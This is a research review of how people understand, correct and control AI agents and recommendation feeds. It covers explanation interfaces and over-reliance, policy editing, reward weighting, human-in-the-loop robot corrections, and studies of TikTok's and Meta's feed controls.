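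People's decisions were no more accurate with the what-if tools than with the static highlights. The tools also did not reduce over-reliance, as people still followed the AI's wrong predictions about as often. But in the two tasks about defendants, people rated the AI's help as more useful when they had the interactive version. Participants in the interactive conditions took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

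These results are compatible with the admissions experiment, which tested whether people understood the algorithm, because Liu and colleagues tested whether people knew when to disagree with it. In one of the tasks about defendants, the AI was right about 65 per cent of the time on the kinds of cases it had trained on. Changing its inputs doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong, so even someone who could predict every output would need some independent knowledge of defendants to identify the errors.

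What-if tools may also direct people's attention to the wrong things. In one of the tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their own predictions. Liu and colleagues call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that letting people explore freely could reinforce their existing prejudices.

### When the explanation becomes a conversation

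*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explainable AI (XAI) works better as a conversation than as a dashboard. The 306 participants judged 10 loan applications. They first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time.

One group received only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including the most important features, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for testing a modified application. One of these groups used a dashboard with tabs. Two used chatbots with buttons and menus, and one of those chatbots also compared the AI's reasons with the user's. The last group could type questions to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.

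The table shows how long people took and how they responded to the advice. The last two columns cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Interface | Minutes | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 50% | 29% |
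| Chatbot with menus | 52 | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that also discussed the user's reasons | 45 | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 | 89% | 48% | 11% |

All the explanations made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. People who had only the advice kept a correct answer 57 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed. Those with the GPT-4 chatbot did so 11 per cent of the time, significantly less often than those with the dashboard. People with the simplest chatbot were significantly more likely to accept good advice than those without explanations. But these changes largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group was less accurate on average than the AI alone.

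He and colleagues tested whether a conversational interface gives people a better understanding than a dashboard. They found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu-based chatbots, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the others at identifying the features that most influenced the AI. Their abstract nevertheless says that a conversational interface can give people a better understanding.

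He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, where people think they understand something better than they do. Fluent answers may strengthen that illusion by making any explanation sound plausible. If so, a newer language model might explain the predictions more accurately and still leave people too willing to accept them. This interpretation is less certain than the change in behaviour, and He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the experiment.

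The experiment also doesn't show that interaction itself causes over-reliance. The dashboard was already interactive, so comparing it with the chatbots tests the effect of conversation. The group with only the advice had no explanations. A static version of the same five explanations might have been just as persuasive.

### What the extra time buys

As in the studies of goal identification, people's opinions of these tools poorly predicted what they learned from them. Preferences still matter, since people are unlikely to keep using a tool they dislike. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checking a language model's reasoning preferred interactive layouts to ordinary text and found them more engaging. But a designer who relies on such ratings could choose a pleasant tool over one that teaches more.

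The extra time may be worthwhile for a dispatcher who will supervise the same robots for months. It is harder to justify for someone judging a single loan application, especially if the result is no more accurate. Interaction could also become more worthwhile if each question were quicker to ask. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) tested an interface for mathematical proofs that let readers try different examples and see the values at each step. Readers gave more correct and detailed answers to questions about the proofs, probably in part because they could set up and switch between examples quickly. The study did not involve learned policies, but a slow simulator could discourage people from asking a second question about a robot's behavior.

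### Not knowing what to ask

To choose a useful question, people need some idea of what they don't know. In Qian and Unhelkar's study, people who chose all their own examples did about as well as those with mixed teaching, although the researchers had expected them to struggle with this. But the robots operated in small worlds, and the interface showed people what they could change. The menus in Amitai and colleagues' debugging study gave similar help, because they included both features that triggered the fault. Someone supervising a real robot may not know that glare or the time of day makes a difference, and so may never think to vary it.

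People can draw the wrong conclusion about an agent even from sensible tests. Suppose a delivery robot switches from route A to route B once the delay on A passes 2.5 minutes. A dispatcher tests delays of one and two minutes, sees the robot take route A both times, and concludes that delays don't affect its choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that tools should propose what-if changes near such tipping points, because people may struggle to find them.

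People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, a problem that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) addresses. For example, a chart of the features behind one loan decision doesn't show what the applicant should change to get a different decision. In earlier interviews for the project, giving people the right explanation for their question did not reliably correct what they had concluded from the first one. The tool therefore displays what the first explanation cannot show, and the trial tests whether this is enough or whether users also need a second explanation.

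Mixed teaching could deal with several of these problems if the program showed people the full range of behaviour before they began testing their own ideas. It might show the dispatcher one situation in which the delivery robot takes route A and another in which it takes route B. The dispatcher would then know that the choice can change, and could look for the delay at which it does.

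## How can people change what a trained agent does?

A dispatcher who learns that the delivery robot gives risk a weight of only 1 may want to change how the robot behaves. People can edit an agent's rules, change its objective weights, correct it while it acts and train it on the corrections, or tell it in words what to do differently. The methods require different knowledge from the user, and each can change the agent's behaviour more or less than the user intended.

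### Editing a teammate's rules

In the video game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used the game to test whether people could improve an AI teammate by editing its policy. As an example of why someone might want to, the paper describes a kitchen where passing ingredients across a counter is an efficient strategy. When a person tried this with an agent from earlier research, the agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining game and the pair scored 0. The pair scored 40 when the person instead adapted to the agent's habit of fetching everything separately.

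For the experiment, Paleja and colleagues trained teammates whose policies were small decision trees. Each fork tests a feature of the game, such as whether the agent is holding an onion. Each leaf, where a branch ends, gives probabilities for actions such as fetching an ingredient. Very small trees are hard to train, so the researchers trained larger ones and then removed branches that were redundant or could never apply. The resulting trees had two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other. Players could add or remove forks, change what they tested, and change the actions and their probabilities. Their trees could have up to 16 leaves, and there was no time limit.

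The 50 participants played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points and were easier to make together. There were ten people in each group:

| Teammate | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The player changed the tree and saw the result |
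| Self-training tree | The agent trained for five minutes using recent play, and the player saw the new tree |
| Visible tree | The player saw the tree but could not change it |
| Hidden tree | The player waited |
| Hidden neural network | The player waited |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the groups with editable trees and the groups with self-training trees improved their scores significantly over the four rounds. Players who could edit the tree also did better than those who could only look at it. Looking at the tree gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it.

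In the kitchen with the barrier, the neural network did better than all four kinds of tree, and no group improved significantly over the rounds. The editors' scores fell after the first round and then recovered, and several editors beat the network group's best score in the last two rounds. In the other kitchen, the network's lead over the editable trees was not significant.

The network started out stronger than the tree because readable policies were harder to train. With simulated partners, it scored 403 to the tree's 315 in the kitchen with the barrier, and 295 to 171 in the second kitchen. The experiment therefore shows that a few rounds of editing may not make up for starting with a weaker policy, but it doesn't show that hiding a policy improves teamwork. In the second kitchen, a simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients earned 408 points, far more than any group did.

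Editing a tree also takes more skill than reading one. Suppose a tree makes the agent put an onion in the pot if it is holding one, and fetch one otherwise. A player who wants onions passed across the counter changes the first action to "place on counter". The agent now does this every time, even when the counter is full of onions and the pot is empty. To prevent this, the player would need to add a fork that tests whether the pot is waiting for an ingredient. Participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Ratings of the editing screen's usability ranged from below 35 to above 75, with an average of 58.

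### Building a slider into the policy

An objective weight is easier to change than a tree, but a trained network normally keeps behaving according to the old weight. Developers can avoid this by training a policy π(a|s, w), which chooses an action from the state s and the weight w. For the delivery robot, one training run might use w = 0.5 and the next w = 4. Each time, the network receives the current weight along with the camera images, and the reward function uses the same weight to score the result. The network learns how to behave at different weights, so a user can later change the weight with a slider without retraining the network.

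*AMOR* (2025) lets users change the reward weights after training and immediately see the effect on simulated characters and robots that imitate recorded movements. This kind of adjustment is reliable only within the range of weights used in training. If the weight on caution ranged from 0 to 5 during training, setting it to 20 might produce clumsy behaviour rather than extreme caution.

Even a perfectly trained slider cannot produce every reasonable behaviour. For example, no value of w makes the delivery robot take route C, although neither A nor B is better than C on both time and risk.

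A weighted sum can never make C the best choice, because a mixture of A and B is better than C. If the robot took A on two trips out of three and B on the third, its average risk would be 1.5, the same as C's, but its average time would be 11.33 minutes, compared with 13 for C. The mixture's average score is therefore better than C's whatever the weight. At least one of A and B must score as well as that average, and so better than C.

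But a customer receives one delivery, not an average, so C may still be the best choice. A different formula can make it available on a slider. Suppose the robot measures how far each route falls short of the best available time and the best available risk, multiplies the shortfall in risk by k, and judges the route by the larger of the two numbers:

| Route | Extra minutes | Extra risk | Larger number at k = 1 | At k = 3 | At k = 5 |
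|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

This slider selects the route with the lowest number, which is A when k is below 2, C when k is between 2 and 4, and B when k is above 4. The designer's choice of formula determines which routes the user can get, and the slider does not show the ones it leaves out.

### Finding the right weights

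A user can balance two goals by trying a few settings, but even specialists struggle with eight. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip an expert preferred in each. They then adjusted the weights so that the preferred clips would earn more reward.

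All participants could see how much reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single number for how well the weights agreed with the expert, the kind of score that had helped practitioners choose between finished reward functions in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. When there are no ties, it is

agreement = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

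If the weights match the expert on 12 of 15 pairs, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. Users can see the score change as soon as they adjust the weights, without training a new agent each time.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents with each participant's final weights. The agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when participants had seen the agreement score, compared with 20 per cent when they had not. Participants who saw the score also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload, but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five participants.

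An interface that makes reward weights easy to change may not help people choose them. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 people, most of them new to reinforcement learning, used sliders and other controls to set up training for simulated users of a computer interface. They generally found this clear, and most of their suggestions concerned changing reward weights, for example to reduce jittery movement. Their ratings don't show whether they could have found weights that reduced it.

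People can also say which behaviours they prefer and let a program work out a reward function from their answers, so they need to recognise good behaviour but don't have to translate it into numerical weights. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested the usual method, judging one pair of behaviours at a time, against an interface that lets people explore and compare whole groups. For the same feedback time, the group interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs.

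### Turning a takeover into training

When a dispatcher steers a delivery robot out of a hedge by remote control, this normally doesn't change the robot's policy. It can if the system records what the dispatcher saw and did, then trains the policy on that data.

This solves a common problem with robots that learn by copying demonstrations. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors can compound. If a gripper drifts away from an object into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may have no good action to take. Suppose the gripper has a 1 per cent chance of drifting at each step. The chance of completing 100 steps without drifting is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so most attempts reach an unfamiliar position.

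DAgger, a method from 2011, collects examples from those unfamiliar situations:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what to do in those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

In a later version called HG-DAgger, the expert takes control when the robot goes wrong, and the system learns from the expert's actions. The expert has to know how to do the task and notice when the robot needs help, but doesn't need to understand the network.

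An agent trained to copy an expert also copies the expert's hesitations and mistakes. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. A person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. A separate classifier detects from camera images when the task is complete, and the robot then receives a reward. The robot can therefore learn from the person's actions and still look for a better way to do the task.

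The system stores demonstrations and corrections in one collection. It stores the robot's own experience and a copy of the corrections in another. Each round of training draws equally from both. If the first contains 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, training uses each correction at least ten times as often as a step the robot took alone. This lets a few minutes of human help influence the policy even when the robot also practises for hours.

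Luo, Xu and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard and assembling a shelf. It reached 100 per cent success on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that learned by imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. On most tasks, the imitation policies had received about as many corrections as HIL-SERL, so the improvement came from how HIL-SERL used the corrections.

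The corrections also mattered for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot's success rate fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard for a person to correct halfway through.

Takeovers became rarer and shorter as training went on and eventually stopped, whereas a person in a permanent fallback role has to catch the same errors every day. But fewer takeovers also give the person less practice, so the loss of skill that Bainbridge described could become a problem again if the robot later meets a situation it can't handle.

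### When corrections teach the wrong lesson

When a person takes over from a robot and finishes its task, the robot can learn to value the mistake that came before. For example, if a robot tilts a memory card and a person then inserts it correctly, the recording shows a tilted card followed by success, so the system may learn to value tilting the card highly. Luo, Xu and colleagues therefore advise against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task, especially early in training. They found that policies improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

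*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a human takeover as evidence against what the robot did just before it. The system lowers the value of up to ten actions immediately before each takeover, relative to actions learned from successful human examples, but it has to estimate how far back the mistake goes.

ReF-HIL also learns which actions are close to those a person might take. Among these, the robot can choose whichever it predicts will work best, with no penalty for departing from the person's example. In one cable-routing test, adding such a penalty cut the success rate from 90 to 45 per cent, though each version was trained only once.

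The researchers compared ReF-HIL with earlier methods on five tasks, giving each method the same 20 demonstrations:

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| Fit a gear | 95% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| Insert a plug | 91.7% | 5% | 0% |
| Route two cables | 95% | 5% | 0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training. HIL-SERL performed poorly, so its earlier 100 per cent should not be treated as a general success rate. Luo, Wang and colleagues had adapted HIL-SERL to a different robot, different tasks and their own training schedule, and its original developers might have got better results. ReF-HIL's results may also depend on its set-up.

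Corrections can also help larger policies that follow instructions. A robot in *PathTime-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts after training on human corrections. Further training based on the outcomes of its attempts made it faster, and it succeeded 58 times.

Outside the laboratory, a poor connection between the person and the robot can limit what corrections teach. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports success rates below expectations. Because of delays, remote operators saw the scene too late and overcorrected, which added unintended jerky movements to the data. The study still recommends letting operators take over during trials, because this would efficiently collect examples of recovery.

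### Correcting a robot in words

Correcting a robot in words takes less skill than steering its arm. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), people gave corrections such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left", and a system named ARCHITECT turned them into changes to the policy and stored the resulting skills in a library. With a full library, people needed fewer corrections to reach the same success rate, and skills from one task helped with another.

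People also noticed problems that an AI model could miss in camera images. When the robot misjudged depth and released an object too far above a surface, a person could see the gap immediately. People also know things that an image may not show, for example that a baseball could slip if the gripper closes too fast.

A worded correction may also leave the policy as it was. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) converts a sentence such as "move left" into a small push that the system adds to the robot's movement. In two examples, the push lasted 0.5 and 0.2 seconds, after which the policy continued alone. The same push can rescue a failing attempt or spoil one that was going well, so its effect on the success rate is

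change = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

Here p is the policy's failure rate without the correction, ρ is the chance that the correction turns a failure into a success, and β is the chance that it turns a success into a failure. Suppose ρ is 50 per cent and β is 10 per cent. The correction then raises the success rate by 8 percentage points if the policy fails 30 per cent of the time, but lowers it by 4 points if the policy fails only 10 per cent of the time.

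Needless advice can hurt a good policy more than a weak one. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a robot's instructions but keeps the original wording when it finds little evidence that a change would help. The paper's own system intervenes only when the robot gets stuck or goes for the wrong object.

The user has to describe the change in terms the system interprets correctly, but a word like "left" may mean the speaker's left or the robot's. The robot may also act on the wrong object even when the instruction is clear. For such cases, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) tests the more direct method of inserting a movement command into the robot's sequence of actions. This bypasses the misunderstanding but does not fix its cause.

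### Control as reassurance

People may value a control even when it changes very little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and earned more money for accurate forecasts. They knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

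In the first study, with 288 people, only 32 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. A second study with 816 people tested how much control they needed:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
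| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Even if a person moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to about 15.5. Yet a limit of 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as a limit of 10.

In a third study, people were about equally satisfied whether they could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or without limit, and less satisfied if they couldn't adjust them at all. In the second round of forecasts, those who chose limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 24.5 for those who made their own forecasts. Letting people adjust the forecasts helped because it made them willing to use a model that was better than their own judgement, since the adjustments themselves made no significant difference to accuracy.

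The same effect could persuade people to accept a bad policy. A company could add a slider that barely changes anything, and users' satisfaction would not reveal the problem. This makes it more tempting to offer the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warned about. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also adjusted individual forecasts rather than the model, so the model would have made the same forecast again for an identical student.

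Giving people control over a model can do more than reassure them. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who choose between forecasting models often avoid the worst one, though they don't always find the best. Letting them choose the model and its settings can also make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust its forecasts afterwards. To find out whether a user's change influenced an agent or only reassured the user, someone has to measure what the agent does before and after it.

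### Checking what else changed

Feedback doesn't always improve an agent, but people tend to assume that theirs has. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to help people notice when it hasn't. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then chose, from a set of pre-trained policies, the one that best matched their corrections. The new policy could easily have side effects. For example, a participant who corrected the agent near lava might get a more cautious policy that also left valuable balls behind.

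After each of five updates, one group was told only that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new policies side by side on one of three kinds of board: the board they had just corrected, a random one, or the one where the two policies' scores differed most. People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at judging whether the update had improved the agent, especially when it had made the agent worse. Showing the corrected board again may confirm that the agent has stopped making one mistake without revealing a new one elsewhere.

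The largest difference between two policies can still mislead. Suppose a new policy scores 5 points more on one board and 1 point less on each of 17 others. The comparison would show the large improvement, although the new policy is 12 points worse overall. The method also needs a formula for the user's preferences to find the right board, but those preferences may be what the user is trying to explain. It is best to look at the average over many situations as well as the largest changes in both directions.

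Chance can also make a useless correction look effective. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robot tried a task three times from each simulated starting point, with no correction. For 39 to 60 per cent of starting points, the three attempts did not all have the same outcome. Suppose each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success. If someone adds a correction and repeats only the 40 failures from 100 attempts, about 24 will succeed even if the correction does nothing. A fair test runs the robot equally often with and without the correction, and includes cases where it succeeded without it.

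How widely someone needs to check depends on what they changed:

| Change | Where behaviour may change |
|---|---|
| A new action at one leaf of a tree | In situations that reach that leaf, and in whatever follows from them |
| A new objective weight | Wherever the goals conflict |
| A network retrained on corrections | Anywhere, including in tasks that nobody corrected |
| A brief push based on a sentence | In the attempts where the system applies it |

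Retraining requires the widest check of an agent's behaviour because the same network weights contribute to many behaviours. Luo, Bai and colleagues note that a policy can forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. A common precaution is to keep training it on examples from the old tasks, but this protects only the behaviour those examples cover.

A dispatcher who raises the delivery robot's risk weight from 1 to 3 will see it switch from route A to the safer route B, as intended. On another delivery, the robot may have to choose between a 10-minute route with a risk of 4 and a 20-minute route with a risk of 0.5. The new weight switches it to the slower route, so that customer waits twice as long. The dispatcher could find such cases before changing the weight by running last month's deliveries through both settings and looking at every trip where the route differs.

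## Do the controls on social media feeds work?

Someone who presses "Not interested" on a cooking video can't easily tell whether it changed their feed, because the posts change from hour to hour anyway and the app doesn't show what would have appeared otherwise. Researchers have used automated accounts to compare feeds with and without the button. On TikTok, it sharply reduced unwanted videos while the accounts kept using it, but the topic often returned once they started watching it again.

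### How a ranking system fills a feed

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook orders posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages:

1. The system gathers all the posts these accounts have shared, except those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules.
2. A lightweight model picks about 500 of them.
3. Other models predict how the user will react to each one.
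4. The system gives each post a score and sorts the posts by it, while keeping a mix of types so that, for example, several videos don't appear in a row.

The predictions include whether the user will scroll past a post, or follow a link and stay on the other site. They rely largely on implicit signals, such as the average time the user spends on each post and how often they quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow come from a separate recommendation system.

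A much simpler score could look like this:

score = 10 × P(watch) + 20 × P(comment) − 30 × P(hide)

P(watch) is the predicted probability that the user will spend more than ten seconds on the post. The numbers 10, 20 and −30 are objective weights. Here are the scores for three invented posts:

| Post | P(watch) | P(comment) | P(hide) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 6.1 |
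| Friend's news | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Football clip | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.1 |

The cooking video comes first, but doubling the weight on comments would put the friend's news ahead, 7.0 points to 6.5. The large platforms' controls mostly let users ask for topics, accounts or words, while engineers set these weights.

### Filters and signals

Suppose the user asks for less cooking. The platform could treat the request as a filter and remove cooking videos before scoring. Or it could treat the request as one more signal and, say, multiply the score of every cooking video by 0.75. The video in the example would then score 4.6 and fall to second place.

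If the user later watches a few cooking videos to the end, the system might raise its prediction for the next one from 0.60 to 0.80. That video's score would then be 8.1 before the reduction and 6.1 after it. This would put it back in first place while the user's request was still in force, whereas a filter would have kept it out.

Facebook's "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons act as signals for ranking posts. Meta introduced them as "Show more" and "Show less" in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), writing that pressing one would temporarily raise or lower a post's ranking score, and that "Show more" would also affect similar posts. Meta's 2026 description of the feed still calls the change temporary but doesn't give its size or duration.

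A platform can also use these instructions as training data. Meta (2022) explained that people press these buttons much less often than they like or comment, so it trained a model to predict their preferences from the few presses it had. Facebook's current system predicts, among other things, how likely a user is to click "Show more" on a post. This lets the system apply a preference to posts the user has never rated, but it is then acting on a prediction of what the user would ask for.

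Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings from March 2026, includes Hidden Words, which hides posts containing words the user chooses. A vegetarian could use it to hide suggested posts with "steak" in the caption or hashtags, but a video of a steak with no caption could still appear. Users can also stop all suggested posts for 30 days, or switch to a feed that bypasses the ranking and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

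### Telling the feed what you want

Platforms have recently begun showing users what the ranking system has inferred about them. Instagram's Your Algorithm displays a list of topics and lets users add or remove them. It reached all US users of Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, in December 2025, after a limited test that began in October. According to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*, users could also view sample videos for each topic.

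In a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained how the list works. Ranking systems store each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together. People can't read these coordinates, but a language model can name a cluster of nearby posts. In Mosseri's example, a photo of an outfit worn by the actor Colman Domingo is close to a video by his stylist, and both are close to the topic "men's fashion".

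A label could also mislead users. Someone who watches such posts because they like the actor may remove "men's fashion" from their list, then see fewer posts about the actor. They might notice this risk from the sample videos, but the list doesn't show which topic led to a particular post.

In June 2026, Instagram extended the control to its main feed. Mosseri wrote that following an account used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed, but that this "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. Even with the new control, users couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). Mosseri said Instagram was working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content.

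On Threads, Meta's text-based platform, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. This suits somebody avoiding spoilers for a TV show, but it is less well suited to somebody avoiding posts about an eating disorder, who would have to ask in public and repeat the request every three days. The feature launched in February in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. In June, Threads added another control, Your Algo.

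Facebook introduced its own plain-language controls for the main feed and Reels on 13 October 2026. Facebook may also ask users what they liked or disliked after they press "Interested" or "Not interested", according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Meta said recommendations would adapt "within the same session", according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

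A fast response may not last, however. Meta's engineers later explained that an interest the user adds gets extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Some boost may be necessary, since the system has no record of the user watching posts on a new topic and might otherwise rank them low. After the boost ends, the ranking of posts on that topic presumably depends on how the user responded to them.

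TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters, but the company says the topic settings do not remove a subject entirely (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*).

| Control | What the user can ask for | How long it lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | More or less of a topic | Not specified at launch | No requests for more from followed accounts, as of June 2026 |
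| Threads' Dear Algo | More or less of anything the user can describe | Three days | The request is public |
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | Topics, or a description in words | Extra weight for a new interest is temporary | Facebook combines the request with other signals |
| TikTok's topic settings | More or less of a topic | Not specified | They reduce a topic without excluding it |
| Hidden Words on Meta's platforms | No posts with certain words | No stated time limit | It can miss posts that don't use those words |

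Researchers have also built prototypes that let people write the rules of their own feed, which goes further than any of these controls.

### What people can learn from X's code

X published the source code of its For You feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, the code showed that the feed uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and that predicted engagement determines which posts people see.

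A user can learn from this that the ranking depends on how people are likely to react. Programmers can also look for particular rules, such as special treatment for some accounts, although they have to trust that X runs the code it published.

The code describes how to run the network, but it doesn't explain why a particular post appeared in someone's feed, because the predictions also depend on the numbers the network learned in training and on the user's history. To answer a what-if query, such as whether the post would have appeared if the user had skipped a similar one yesterday, someone would have to run the trained network on both versions of that history. Participants in Popowski and colleagues' experiment could work out some ranking rules because these used a few counts, such as likes and replies, but a transformer doesn't normally have a rule short enough to guess.

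Publishing code also gives users no new way to change their feed. It mainly helps specialists inspect the system.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can get TikTok to stop showing them a topic. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, relies heavily on implicit signals. Its "Not interested" button is hard to find because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

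To measure the button's effect, the researchers needed accounts that had the same history but then behaved differently. They ran TikTok on simulated Android phones, recorded the data that one account sent about the videos it watched, and sent the same data to TikTok from new accounts. TikTok then treated each new account as if it had watched those videos. When the researchers tested the method, four cloned accounts received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and many more than three accounts with no history.

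The first test used cooking videos. Two clones kept watching them, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested". Each clone went through 200 videos, so each pair saw 400.

| What the accounts did | Cooking videos among 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Marked "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking in the feed by almost half, and the button cut it by 84 per cent. Accounts that used the button saw about as little cooking as accounts that had never shown an interest in it.

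These figures also show why users would have difficulty judging the button for themselves. An account that kept watching saw about 6 cooking videos in every 20. If each video were an independent draw, a feed with that average would still show 3 or fewer in about one of every ten sets of 20. A user who sees only 3 after pressing the button may therefore be seeing chance variation.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran a longer experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, which made fifteen runs. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

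1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through the For You page, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Four clones of the account tried to get rid of the topic. Two skipped everything, and two marked videos on the topic "Not interested".
3. One clone in each pair went on as before, and the other started watching the topic again.

In the first phase, the topic's share of the feed rose quickly, reaching 44.5 per cent for cooking and betting and 38 per cent for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything from the start, the share was 8.5 per cent for cooking and 1.5 per cent each for betting and fitness.

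The second phase confirmed that both the button and skipping reduce how often a topic appears in the feed. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs and about as well in the other five. This was a fairly tough test of the button, because the accounts that used it watched each video before marking it, and watching normally counts as a sign of interest.

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues recorded a "relapse" if the clone that had gone back to watching saw significantly more of the topic than its twin:

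| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after the button. The button's effect therefore seems to last longer, but watching the topic again can still override it. Five runs per topic are too few to tell whether betting really returns less often than cooking.

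A relapse here means a significant difference from the twin, so the topic didn't necessarily return to its original level. The experiment also had no account that stopped pressing the button and skipped the topic from then on, so it shows what can happen to people who start watching again, but not whether the topic comes back by itself.

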